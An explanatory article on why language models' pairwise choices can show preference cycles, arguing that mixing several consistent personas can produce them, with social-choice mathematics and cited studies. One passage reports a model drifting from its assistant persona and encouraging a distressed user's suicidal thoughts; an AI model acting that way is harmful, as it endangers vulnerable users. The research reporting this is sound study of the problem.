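# Apparent intransitivity in language model choices from mixing consistent characters

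## What does it mean to call a language model's choices transitive?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers study what these models "prefer" by asking them to choose between pairs of options. Sometimes a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, a pattern decision theorists call a cycle. They call preferences transitive when preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. A cycle has traditionally counted as a sign that the chooser has no consistent ranking of the options.

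A language model can answer as different characters on different occasions. Pooling those characters' answers can produce a cycle even if each character's preferences are perfectly consistent, much as Condorcet showed for voters in the eighteenth century. A cycle in a model's choices may therefore not be evidence of inconsistent preferences. Whether this explains the cycles in actual models is disputed. "Preference" here means a pattern in choices and implies nothing about experience.

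### Forced choice and choice probability

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tell a model that two options describe observations about the state of the world, and ask which implied state it would prefer. In one of their prompts, option A is that OpenAI's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) escape permanent deletion, and option B is that "you" save a child from terminal illness. The prompt ends by telling the model to reply with only "A" or "B". This format, called forced choice, does not let the model abstain or declare a tie. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports that models facing hard ethical pairs often refuse anyway, or state that they are picking at random. The options can be almost anything. Chawla, Thompson and Young used jokes, city populations, the half-lives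 of isotopes, and people in the path of a runaway car. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had the model choose which of two tasks to complete, drawing the pairs from a pool of 6,000 tasks.

One reply to such a question is weak evidence, because the model draws its reply at random. If it gives "A" a probability of 0.7, it will still answer "B" about three times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the model draws from its computed probabilities, and at temperature 0 it returns the most probable answer. For most of their experiments, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times at temperature 1 and counted the answers.

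A model's choice can depend on the order of the options as well as on chance. When the options are close, some models pick whichever one is labeled A, even after the researcher swaps the two. Researchers usually correct for this with order averaging, which means asking about each pair in both orders and pooling the answers. Chawla and colleagues went further, combining both orders with each of four wordings of the question and giving the options random labels.

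The result is a choice probability, P(AB), the share of repeated trials in which the model chose A over B. Its meaning depends on how the trials are run. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used twenty trials per pair, ten with the options in each order, at temperature 0. At that setting, identical prompts should get nearly identical replies, at least from a model that answers without reasoning first, so most of the variation in the pooled figure comes from the order. A value of one half therefore probably means that the model kept picking the same answer letter, whichever option it stood for. At temperature 1, it could equally mean that the model was choosing at random.

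Whichever recipe is used, a P(AB) of 0.7 could arise in at least two ways. The model may have one ranking with A slightly ahead, and noise sometimes changes its answer to B. Or seven draws in ten may produce a character that always chooses A, and the other three a character that always chooses B.

### Why a utility function needs transitivity

We first consider a chooser whose preferences involve no chance. Its preferences are complete if, for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences with both properties coherent.

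A utility function gives each option a number so that the preferred option in any pair has the higher number. No such function exists if the preferences form a cycle. If the chooser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the numbers would have to satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible because U(A) cannot be greater than itself.

Conversely, a utility function can represent any complete and transitive preferences over a finite number of options. If there are no ties, one such function scores each option by the number of options it beats. If A beats B, then by transitivity A beats everything B beats, as well as B itself, so A's score is at least one higher. If ties are allowed, indifference must also be transitive, so if A ties with B and B ties with C, A must tie with C. The scores represent only the order of preference, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as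 scores of 100, 7 and 1.

A claim that a model "has a utility function" over some list of outcomes includes the claim that its preferences over them are free of cycles. Ajayi and colleagues argue that this also matters in practice, because nobody can trust an agent whose choice in one situation doesn't help predict its choice in the next. They look for a cycle in which a model prefers A to B, and prefers A+, an improved version of A, to A, yet picks B over A+.

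Real data consist of choice probabilities, so we need a rule for turning them into preferences. The common rule counts A as preferred to B when P(AB), the probability that the model chooses A over B, is above one half. This is the majority relation, and when it has no cycles, the choices satisfy what mathematical psychologists call weak stochastic transitivity. For example, if P(AB) = 0.7 and P(BC) = 0.6, the model must choose A over C at least half the time to meet this condition.

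Single answers are a much poorer guide to whether a model's choices are transitive than the majority relation is. Suppose a model favours A over B, B over C and A over C, each with probability 0.7, and draws each answer independently. The majority relation is transitive, but asking about each pair once will produce a cycle 21 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 for the cycle in one direction, plus 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 for the other). A model that chose by tossing a fair coin would produce a cycle only slightly more often, 25 per cent of the time. A cycle among single answers therefore shows very little, and only asking about each pair repeatedly can reveal whether the model has a stable pattern of choices.

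### What a character is, and why one model might hold several

A character is a way of answering that a model can take on, with its own ranking of the options. Most authors use the word "persona" and include more in its meaning. Keeling and Street (2026) use "characters" for simulated person-like things that at least appear to have stable behavioural and psychological dispositions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because their values stay the same. Only the ranking matters for transitivity, so two voices with the same ranking count as one character here, even if their tone differs.

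The first reason to expect several characters lies in pretraining, the long opening phase in which a model learns to predict the next word of an enormous body of text. Millions of people wrote that text, and they did not agree with one another. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the thing to be learned as a mixture:

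p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next utterance, c is the conversation so far, and z is the hidden state of the speaker, including beliefs, goals and mood. The formula describes sampling a speaker who fits the conversation, then sampling what that speaker would say. When the conversation reveals little about the speaker, many different speakers could fit it.

Kang and colleagues infer that if a pretrained model is given a few demographic traits and produces dialogue in two separate runs, the further traits that emerge in one run will probably clash with those in the other. They do not count this as a model error, because the original traits fitted many different people and the two runs settled on different ones. This bears directly on cycles, since a typical forced-choice prompt describes no speaker at all and so narrows the range of possible speakers even less.

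The second reason is post-training, the later phase in which a company turns the raw predictor (the "base model") into an assistant. This phase relies partly on feedback from human raters, and Chawla and colleagues point out that different raters may apply different values to the same comparison. They call the result a "parliament of thoughts", in which each answer comes from a weighted collection of perspectives.

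In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) give an older and more general version of the idea. They describe a chatbot as more like an improvising performer than an actor with a script, because it doesn't commit to one role at the start. At each point there is a distribution of characters consistent with the conversation so far, which they call a superposition, and each new sentence narrows it.

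Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user tells the chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose an object at the start, but the chatbot generates each answer to be consistent with the earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks for the object, it names something that fits. If the user then regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it never settled on one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think of the chatbot's character in the same way. The conversation constrains which character appears, but sampling again can produce a different one. However, they say explicitly that they are describing the base model before any fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, and almost everyone who measures preferences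 uses models that have had this fine-tuning.

### Characters after post-training

Work from 2025 and 2026 has applied the idea to trained assistants. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. More formally, each training example counts as evidence about what the Assistant is like, raising the weight of some hypotheses and lowering that of others. Training leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, and chance and context affect which one appears in a given run. The paper explicitly does not claim that there is a single coherent persona across contexts.

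*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same structure in the internal activity of three open models. The researchers instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, collected 1,200 responses per role, and averaged the model's internal activity over them into vectors. They averaged responses that fully took on a role separately from those that did so only in part, so one role could yield two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 in total. The main line of variation among these vectors ran from assistant-like roles, such as reviewer and evaluator, to fantastical ones, such as bard and leviathan. The default Assistant sat almost at the assistant-like end, but emotionally charged conversations, and ones that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, moved it away. In one simulated exchange with a distressed user, Llama 3.3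 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. The paper concludes that post-training steers a model to a region of character space but "only loosely tethers" it there.

Two experiments compared the rankings of different characters. Gilg and colleagues measured task choices under several character prompts and found that the utilities of an "evil" character had a very weak negative correlation (−0.146) with those of the default Assistant. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those of Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. So a trained model can produce quite different rankings when prompted to play different characters. In both experiments, though, the researchers named the character in the prompt. These correlations don't show whether a model ever draws on more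 than one ranking when it answers a plain question that names nobody.

### The case for one stable character

Many researchers would expect a plain question to bring up the same character every time, because companies train for that. Anthropic, for example, shapes its Claude models towards a written description of a single character and its values. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, accordingly treat the helpful assistant as a privileged persona, stable enough to recognise from one conversation to the next. Kang and colleagues' mixture formula gives a clean reason to expect many speakers, but they restrict it to pretrained models. They argue that post-training aims at a single "voice", and that in the trained model the personality part of z no longer depends much on the conversation. They compared seven models before and after post-training. For the pretrained versions,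 human dialogue was about as predictable as their own output. For the post-trained versions, their own output was very predictable and human dialogue much less so, as we would expect if the range of speakers had narrowed.

Even the evidence for drift partly supports the one-character view. Lu and colleagues found that bounded tasks, how-to questions and coding requests kept the models in their default character, and a question that calls for a one-letter answer is a very bounded task.

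Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether their fitted utilities changed when the questions were presented differently. They asked the questions in seven languages, reworded them, relabelled the options, and placed them inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same. Mazeika and colleagues take their results as a whole to show that models have coherent values, but the robustness checks alone don't show that a model has one steady character, because a fixed mixture of characters could also produce stable utilities. If 60 per cent of draws bring up one character and 40 per cent another, any rewording that leaves those shares unchanged also leaves every choice probability unchanged.

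The argument from a single voice has a similar gap, because Kang and colleagues measured how models talk. A model could keep one tone in every conversation and still rank moral dilemmas differently from one draw to the next, or keep one ranking while its tone varied. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes the view that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, along with whatever values those fragments contain. An assistant built this way might fit neither camp well, since it could be one stable character whose own choices are intransitive. Its cycles would then be real, and sorting answers by character would not remove them.

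It is uncertain how long any of these accounts will stay accurate. The summary of Anthropic's *persona selection model* notes that post-training grew substantially in scale during 2025, and raises the worry that longer, more intensive post-training will make models less persona-like.

### Four things "the model's preferences" can refer to

Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "a language model's choices", because it is unclear what makes the choices. Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask where the mind in a language model would be, if there were one. Beckmann and Butlin review the candidates: the model as an abstract function, the hardware that runs it, the run of a model on a single conversation, the thread of a conversation that may pass from one model to another, and the persona. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers chooses something tied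 to the thread. Beckmann and Butlin report that he rejects the abstract model partly because it behaves too differently across contexts for any coherent description to fit. They consider the run on a single conversation a strong candidate and two persona-based views serious rivals.

We can test whether a language model's choices are transitive without deciding whether the model has a mind, but we must decide which answers belong together. There are four main options.

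| "The model's preferences" as | Answers it covers | What a cycle would take |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | A single reply to a single pair | Impossible, since a cycle needs at least three answers |
| One conversation | All replies within one context, where later replies can depend on earlier ones | The model contradicts itself in front of the same user |
| One character | All replies given in that character, in whatever conversation it appears | The character has no consistent ranking |
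| All answers pooled | Every reply to every pair, whoever "gave" it | Either of the two faults above, or a mixture of consistent characters |

The third row is harder to observe than the others, because replies are not labelled by character and the same character can appear in many conversations. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) draws a parallel distinction for the welfare debate: two systems may realise the same "functional self" and still be separate candidates for moral concern. To study one character's preferences, researchers have to fix the character with a prompt, as Gilg and colleagues did, or infer the characters from patterns in the pooled data, as Chawla and colleagues try to do.

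Published studies mostly report the fourth row, and their way of collecting answers makes the gap between the third and fourth rows as wide as possible. They usually ask each question in a fresh conversation, which keeps the answers statistically independent, as Mazeika and colleagues stress that theirs are. Within one conversation, the model can see its earlier answers and may keep to a ranking simply because it has already written half of it down. But on the role-play account, those earlier answers would also keep the character consistent, by narrowing the range of characters that still fit. Kang and colleagues advise anyone who wants consistent output from a simulated person to add each newly revealed trait to the context before the next query. Without any earlier answers in the context, a new character could answer each time.

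If a model has three equally likely characters and a researcher asks it about A and B, then B and C, then C and A, each in a new conversation, the chance that one character answers all three questions is one in nine. Otherwise, at least two characters share the three answers, and a cycle among those answers need not mean that any character contradicted itself. Repeating the questions does not remove the mixing. If the researcher asks about each pair ten times, each character gives about ten of the thirty answers. Every choice probability then combines the three characters' rankings, so the pooled answers can still show a cycle when each character is consistent. A user, by contrast, receives one sampled response, as Chawla and colleagues observe, so individual replies can differ in substance even when the average looks stable.

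## How can characters with consistent rankings produce a cycle together?

The smallest example has three characters and three options. Suppose each new conversation brings up one of the three characters with equal probability. One ranks A first, B second and C last, or ABC for short. The other two rank them BCA and CAB. Each character always answers according to its own ranking.

| Character's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
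|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | A | B | A |
| BCA | B | B | C |
| CAB | A | C | C |
| Pooled answers | A, two thirds of the time | B, two thirds of the time | C, two thirds of the time |

Over many conversations, P(AB), P(BC) and P(CA) all come to 2/3, so the majority relation counts A as preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. No character has this cyclic preference. The cycle arises because a different two of the three characters form the majority for each pair of options. ABC and CAB choose A over B, ABC and BCA choose B over C, and BCA and CAB choose C over A.

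Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, apply the same numbers to one person. Jim, a doctoral student, meets his adviser every Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and each time offers her a choice between two of three places on campus: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). After thirty offers of each pair, she has picked A over B twenty times, B over C twenty times, and C over A twenty times. Jim begins to doubt her rationality. She then explains that she always picks the place nearer to where she has been teaching. On Mondays she teaches beside the alumni centre, so her ranking is ABC. On Wednesdays she teaches beside the library, so it is BCA, and on Fridays she teaches across the street from the coffee shop, so it is CAB. Distances from a single spot cannot form a cycle, so her preferences were transitive each day.

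The story is a criticism of experiments that claimed to find intransitive people. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that "inconsistent" can mean wanting different things at different times or having preferences that break the rules of utility theory. Jim's adviser is inconsistent only in the first sense. Her wishes change with the day, and Jim could have worked this out from her timetable. A researcher studying a language model has no timetable and has to guess from the answers alone whether anything like one exists.

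### Voters and criteria

The Marquis de Condorcet described the three rankings, and the voting paradox they produce, in 1785. Chawla and colleagues trace the observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, applied Condorcet's paradox to one person's preferences, with criteria in place of voters. May's theory predicts cycles when those preferences rest on many criteria. For example, a person might compare three flats by rent, size and distance from work. Rent ranks the flats ABC, size ranks them BCA, and distance ranks them CAB. If the person takes whichever flat is better on two of the three criteria, they will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

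May concluded that utility theory cannot describe people's preferences in many economic situations, even approximately. Regenwetter and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite from the same arithmetic. The conclusions differ because the choosers use the rankings differently. Jim's adviser applies one ranking per day, while the flat-hunter applies all three to every choice and really does have cyclic preferences. A language model could resemble either, depending on how it produces its answers.

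### How much weight each character needs

The characters need not be equally likely. Let the weights a, b and c be the chances that ABC, BCA and CAB answer, so that a + b + c = 1. Only BCA picks B over A, so P(AB) = 1 − b. Only CAB picks C over B, so P(BC) = 1 − c. Only ABC picks A over C, so P(CA) = 1 − a. All three probabilities are above one half exactly when all three weights are below one half.

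For example, weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 produce a cycle, with P(AB) = 0.65, P(BC) = 0.75 and P(CA) = 0.60. These three probabilities always add up to 2, and no mixture of consistent rankings can give a higher total. Weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 produce no cycle, because P(CA) drops to 0.45. If all divisions of the weight among these three characters were equally likely, a quarter of them would produce a cycle.

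A very rare character can be enough to complete a cycle. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, describe an electorate that splits evenly between ABC and BCA, except for one voter who ranks CAB. With 101 voters, A beats B by 51 to 50, B beats C by 100 to 1, and C beats A by 51 to 50. A character that appeared in one conversation in a hundred could complete a cycle in a language model's choices in the same way. But two of the choice probabilities would then be about 0.505, and a test with ten or twenty trials per pair could not distinguish them from ties.

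Two characters can never produce a majority cycle, however many options there are. If one has more than half the weight, its choice wins every pair, so the majority relation is that character's ranking. The same is true in a larger group when one character has more than half the weight. If each of the two characters has exactly half, an option wins a pair only when both choose it. When both prefer A to B and B to C, both also prefer A to C, so C cannot beat A to complete a cycle.

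A diagram in Chawla and colleagues' paper nonetheless shows two rankings, ABC and BCA, producing a cycle. This can happen when each question is asked only once. Suppose the two characters are equally likely and one is drawn afresh for each question. If ABC answers the question about A and B, and BCA answers the question about C and A, the answers are A over B and C over A. Both characters choose B over C, so the three answers form a cycle. The chance of this is one in four. Asking each question many times removes the cycle, because P(AB) and P(CA) both settle at one half.

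Three options allow six rankings, and a model might have characters with any of them. Feld and Grofman simplify this case by noting that opposite rankings cancel. ABC and CBA disagree about every pair, so if they are equally likely, they have no effect on who wins. Only three differences in weight matter: ABC minus CBA, BCA minus ACB, and CAB minus BAC. Elsholtz and List (2005), in *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*, give the exact condition. There is a cycle when the three differences are all positive or all negative and each is smaller in size than the other two combined. If no character ranks the options CBA, ACB or BAC, this reduces to the rule that every weight must be below one half.

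Because of this cancelling, a small part of a mixture can determine the whole majority relation. Suppose 94 per cent of a model's answers come from characters spread evenly over all six rankings. These answers split evenly on every pair, as coin tosses would, so the other 6 per cent determine each majority. If those come equally from ABC, BCA and CAB, they produce a cycle in which each probability is 0.51. If they all come from one character, the majority relation is that character's ranking. Feld and Grofman emphasise the hopeful implication that a few voters who agree with one another can give a whole electorate transitive majorities.

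### Drawing one character or holding a vote

If a model's answer probabilities come from a weighted mixture of characters, sampling a reply at temperature 1 is equivalent to picking one character at random by weight and giving that character's answer. At temperature 0, the model always gives the answer shared by characters with more than half the total weight, which is in effect a majority vote on every question.

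At temperature 0, a model with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 will therefore behave like May's flat-hunter, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A every time. A mixture of consistent characters can produce this perfectly repeatable cycle, even though such cycles look like the best possible evidence of an intransitive ranking because noise can't explain them. Ajayi and colleagues collected their answers at temperature 0, so this possibility applies to their data.

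With three equally likely characters and one question about each pair, the chance of a cycle depends heavily on how the answers are chosen. If the same character answers all three questions, as it might within one conversation, there is never a cycle. If a character is drawn anew for each question, a cycle appears one time in three (8/27 for A over B over C over A, plus 1/27 for the reverse). If the model always gives its most likely answer, a cycle appears every time.

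The comparison with a vote works best for a model that replies immediately with a single letter. If a model reasons first, picking the most likely next token at each step, its first few words may suit one character much better than the others. The rest of the reasoning would then probably follow that character, even if that character has less than half the weight. The model could therefore give the same answer every time even though the majority favors a different one.

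Both readings also assume the weights are the same for every pair. The formulas above don't apply if the question about A and B tends to elicit a cautious character and the question about B and C tends to elicit a reckless one.

### Rankings that cannot form a cycle

In Condorcet's three rankings, each option comes first once, second once and last once. Many sets of rankings lack this property, and some of those cannot produce a cycle however the rankings are weighted.

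The best-known case is Duncan Black's single-peaked preferences, where the options can be placed along a line so that every voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Suppose the options are low, medium and high risk. A cautious character prefers low to medium and medium to high, a bold character has the reverse order, and a moderate character puts medium first. Condorcet's example requires each option to come last in one of the rankings, so these characters can't produce it because none of them puts medium last.

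*A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions* (Sen, 1966) gives a more general condition called value restriction. Every set of three options must include one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. Black's condition is the "never last" version.

Elsholtz and List give a short proof that value restriction prevents cycles. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. Voters who rank ABC are on the winning side both times, and voters who rank CBA are on the losing side both times. Everyone else is on each side once, so they cancel out when the two margins are added. The total is still positive, so more voters must rank ABC than CBA, and at least one voter must rank ABC. If C also beats A, the same argument with the other pairs shows that some voter must rank BCA and some voter CAB. Each option is then first in one of these three rankings, second in another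 and third in the other, which contradicts value restriction. A cycle in the other direction requires CBA, BAC and ACB, which contradict it in the same way.

If there are no ties, any cycle of more than three options contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step reduces longer cycles to three options, so researchers looking for cycles in a model's choices can usually check only triples.

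These conditions are demanding if every voter has to meet them. For a given left-to-right order of the options, Feld and Grofman calculate that 67 per cent of the possible rankings of three options are single-peaked, but only 13 per cent of the rankings of five and 1 per cent of the rankings of seven. Majorities can still be transitive when the conditions aren't met, because opposite rankings cancel. In *General concepts of value restriction and preference majority*, Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman (2003) found transitive majorities in all four American election surveys they examined, although the voters' rankings violated Sen's condition.

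How likely a language model's characters are to produce a cycle therefore depends on how they differ. Simulated politicians who differ mainly from left to right should seldom produce one on political questions. A cycle seems more likely when the characters have different priorities, for example if one puts honesty first, another avoiding harm, and another obeying the law. Even then, the three rankings would have to follow Condorcet's pattern.

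### How often random rankings cycle

To estimate how common cycles are without any such structure, theorists usually assume that each voter's ranking is random, with all rankings equally likely. They call this the impartial culture. With three voters and three options, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of rankings, and 12 of them (5.6 per cent) give a cycle.

The figure rises to about 9 per cent with very many voters, as Guilbaud first calculated in 1952. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) collects the results for longer lists of options. It gives the chance that some option beats all the others, which the table below converts to the chance that no option does.

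| Number of options | No overall winner, three voters | No overall winner, very many voters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 9% |
| 4 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 16% | 25% |
| 6 | 20% | 32% |
| 7 | 24% | 37% |
| 8 | 27% | 42% |

With ten options and very many voters, the chance of having no overall winner is 49 per cent. With three options, having no winner means there is a cycle, and vice versa. With more options, there can also be a cycle among those below the winner, so the chance of at least one cycle is higher than the table shows. If the number of voters stays small while the number of options grows, an overall winner becomes very unlikely. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) shows that for three voters and n options, the chance of a winner shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

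The cycle rate is the share of triples that form a cycle. Each triple works like a separate three-option election, so if the characters' rankings are random, the expected rate doesn't depend on the number of options. With three equally likely characters, it would be 5.6 per cent for five options or fifty. Fifty options make 19,600 triples, though, so that rate would still mean more than a thousand cycles.

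The chance of a cycle among three options is only 9 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if a coin toss decided each pair. Harrison-Trainor explains the difference by noting that each voter's own ranking is transitive. An option that beats one rival is therefore more likely to beat the other, which makes a transitive result more likely.

Random rankings are also close to a worst case. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, prove that for three options and very many voters, no other population gives a higher chance of a cycle, unless the population's own majorities already form one. They also cite a lower figure, 1 in 16, for when every division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. This is probably a better starting guess when nobody knows how much weight a language model gives each character. The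 9 per cent figure describes a model with a huge number of characters whose rankings are unrelated. Its choice probabilities would all be very close to one half, so detecting its cycles would take an enormous number of trials.

*The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that the chance of a cycle among random rankings reaches its maximum when all the pairwise votes are almost even.

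A single near-tie can mislead a researcher who works with a small sample. Tsetlin and colleagues describe a population in which slightly more than half the voters rank ABC and the rest divide equally between BCA and CAB. The true majority relation is transitive, but a sample of any fixed size can show a cycle almost half the time if ABC's majority is thin enough. Suppose a model gives ABC a weight of 0.52 and the others 0.24 each. Then P(AB) and P(BC) are 0.76, and P(CA) is 0.48. A researcher who asks about each pair 21 times will almost always find majorities for A over B and B over C. About 43 per cent of such experiments will also show a majority for C over A by chance, so about 42 per cent will show a cycle. A large enough sample would remove this false cycle, but it would make the cycle from weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 clearer.

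A 1987 theorem by Debord, cited by Harrison-Trainor, implies that any pattern of wins and losses among any number of options can come from some set of consistent rankings. A researcher who knows only which option won each pair therefore cannot rule out a mixture of consistent characters. To do that, the researcher would also need to know the sizes of the majorities.

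## Which cycles are too strong for any mixture of consistent rankings?

A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. A ranking that agreed with all three would put A above itself. A ranking that agreed with none would put B above A, A above C, and C above B, which is the same cycle in reverse. So every ranking agrees with one or two of the three choices. ABC, BCA and CAB agree with two each, and their opposites, CBA, ACB and BAC, agree with one each.

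In a mixture of rankings, each answer comes from one consistent ranking, drawn at random from a fixed set of weighted rankings. The cycle sum, P(AB) + P(BC) + P(CA), is then the average number of these three choices that a drawn ranking agrees with. An average of ones and twos lies between 1 and 2:

1 ≤ P(AB) + P(BC) + P(CA) ≤ 2

Since P(CA) = 1 − P(AC), the upper limit can also be written as

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

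This is called the triangle inequality because it can also be written as P(CA) ≤ P(CB) + P(BA), which resembles the rule that a straight route between two places is never longer than a route through a third. The lower limit on the cycle sum is the same inequality applied to the reverse cycle.

If all three choices in a cycle have probabilities above 2/3, they sum to more than 2, and no mixture of consistent rankings can produce the cycle. Three equally likely characters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB reach this limit, with each choice at exactly 2/3. One probability can be higher than 2/3 if the other two are low enough to keep the sum at or below 2.

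If all combinations of three probabilities above one half were equally likely, five sixths of the resulting cycles would be too strong for any mixture of consistent rankings to produce.

The same reasoning works for longer loops. Any ranking must disagree with at least one choice in a loop, so the probabilities of the choices in a loop of k options can add up to at most k − 1. The lowest of them can therefore be as high as 0.75 in a loop of four and 0.8 in a loop of five. A mixture reaches these limits when it has k equally likely characters, each ranking the options in loop order from a different starting point. With ten options, a model could choose each option over the next, and the last over the first, 90 per cent of the time, even though every character was consistent.

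Researchers still need to check only triples. For four options, two of the triangle inequalities are

P(AB) + P(BC) ≤ 1 + P(AC)

P(AC) + P(CD) ≤ 1 + P(AD)

Adding the two inequalities cancels P(AC) and leaves P(AB) + P(BC) + P(CD) ≤ 2 + P(AD). Because P(AD) + P(DA) = 1, adding P(DA) to both sides gives the limit of 3 for the whole loop. If a long loop exceeds its limit, at least one triple must exceed the limit for triples.

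### Other ways to exceed the bound

If a cycle sum is above 2, the choices can't come from randomly sampling a fixed mixture of consistent rankings, but this doesn't prove that any character has cyclic preferences. At temperature 0, even a mixture of consistent characters can make the same cyclic choices every time, which gives a cycle sum of 3. The bound therefore applies to answers sampled at temperature 1, or to the model's underlying answer probabilities, but not to answers at temperature 0.

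The limit of 2 also requires the weights to be the same for every pair. If the question about A and B always brought up ABC, the question about B and C always brought up BCA, and the question about C and A always brought up CAB, the cycle sum would again be 3. Moving a share d of the weight between characters changes any choice probability by at most d, so the cycle sum can rise to at most 2 + 3d. If each choice in a cycle has probability 0.8, the sum is 2.4, so at least one of the three questions must shift at least 13 per cent of the weight, whatever the model's usual weights are. That seems quite possible if one question is about money and another is about death.

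Random slips are a less likely explanation. If each character gives the opposite of its preferred answer with the same small probability e on every question, each choice probability moves towards one half and the highest possible cycle sum falls to 2 − e. Slips can push the sum above 2 only if they are more common for some pairs than for others.

### Transitive majorities that no mixture fits

Choices can also break the triangle inequality when the majority relation has no cycle. In a story by Regenwetter and colleagues, Jim considers switching to another student's adviser, who chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time. The majority relation is ABC, so these choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and Jim thinks this adviser looks more rational than his own.

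But he can't be choosing the nearest place, as Jim's own adviser does. If he were, he would be closer to B than to A at most 10 per cent of the time, and closer to C than to B at most 10 per cent of the time. Whenever he is closer to C than to A, at least one of these must be true, so he would choose C over A at most 20 per cent of the time. He actually does so 30 per cent of the time, which Regenwetter and colleagues point out would be impossible wherever he taught.

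*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which P(AB) and P(BC) are both 1 but P(AC) is one half. A language model could easily produce these numbers. It might answer the first two questions on their merits but, because A and C are hard to compare, always pick whichever of them came first. Averaging over the two orders would then give P(AC) = 0.5. The model would have one ranking but apply it unreliably to one pair.

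Weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality are therefore separate conditions, and choices can satisfy either, both or neither.

| P(AB) | P(BC) | P(AC) | Cycle sum | Majority relation | Fits a mixture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.7 | Transitive | Yes |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.0 | Cycle | Yes, just |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 2.1 | Transitive | No |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.4 | Cycle | No |

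Weak stochastic transitivity describes a chooser who has one ranking and follows it at least half the time on every pair. A mixture instead draws one of many rankings for each answer and always follows it. The second row of the table therefore looks irrational only under weak stochastic transitivity, and the third only under the mixture account.

### The linear ordering polytope

For three options, the probabilities P(AB), P(BC) and P(AC) are the coordinates of a point in a cube with sides of length 1. A chooser who always follows the same ranking is at a corner of this cube, because every probability is 0 or 1. Six of the eight corners correspond to rankings, and the other two correspond to the two possible cycles.

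With three options, a mixture is a weighted average of the six ranking corners, so the possible mixtures fill the solid that has those corners as its vertices. This solid is the cube with its two cyclic corners sliced off, and the triangle inequalities define the two slices. Mathematicians call it the linear ordering polytope (a polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions). For n options, the polytope has n(n − 1)/2 dimensions, one for each pair of options, and n! corners, one for each ranking.

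*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) compares the size of this polytope with the size of the region that satisfies weak stochastic transitivity.

| Number of options | Satisfies weak stochastic transitivity | Fits a mixture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 67% | 63% |
| 4 | 38% | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | 12% | 5% | 3% |

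The percentages are shares of all possible choice probabilities. With five options, 95 per cent of these are incompatible with the mixture model, even though it allows an unlimited number of characters and Loomes and Sugden once called it "difficult to reject". A good fit on a reasonably long list of options is therefore informative.

With up to five options, the triangle inequalities describe the polytope completely, so if every triple satisfies them, some mixture of rankings fits all the data. Five options have ten triples, each with two possible cycles, so there are twenty inequalities to check.

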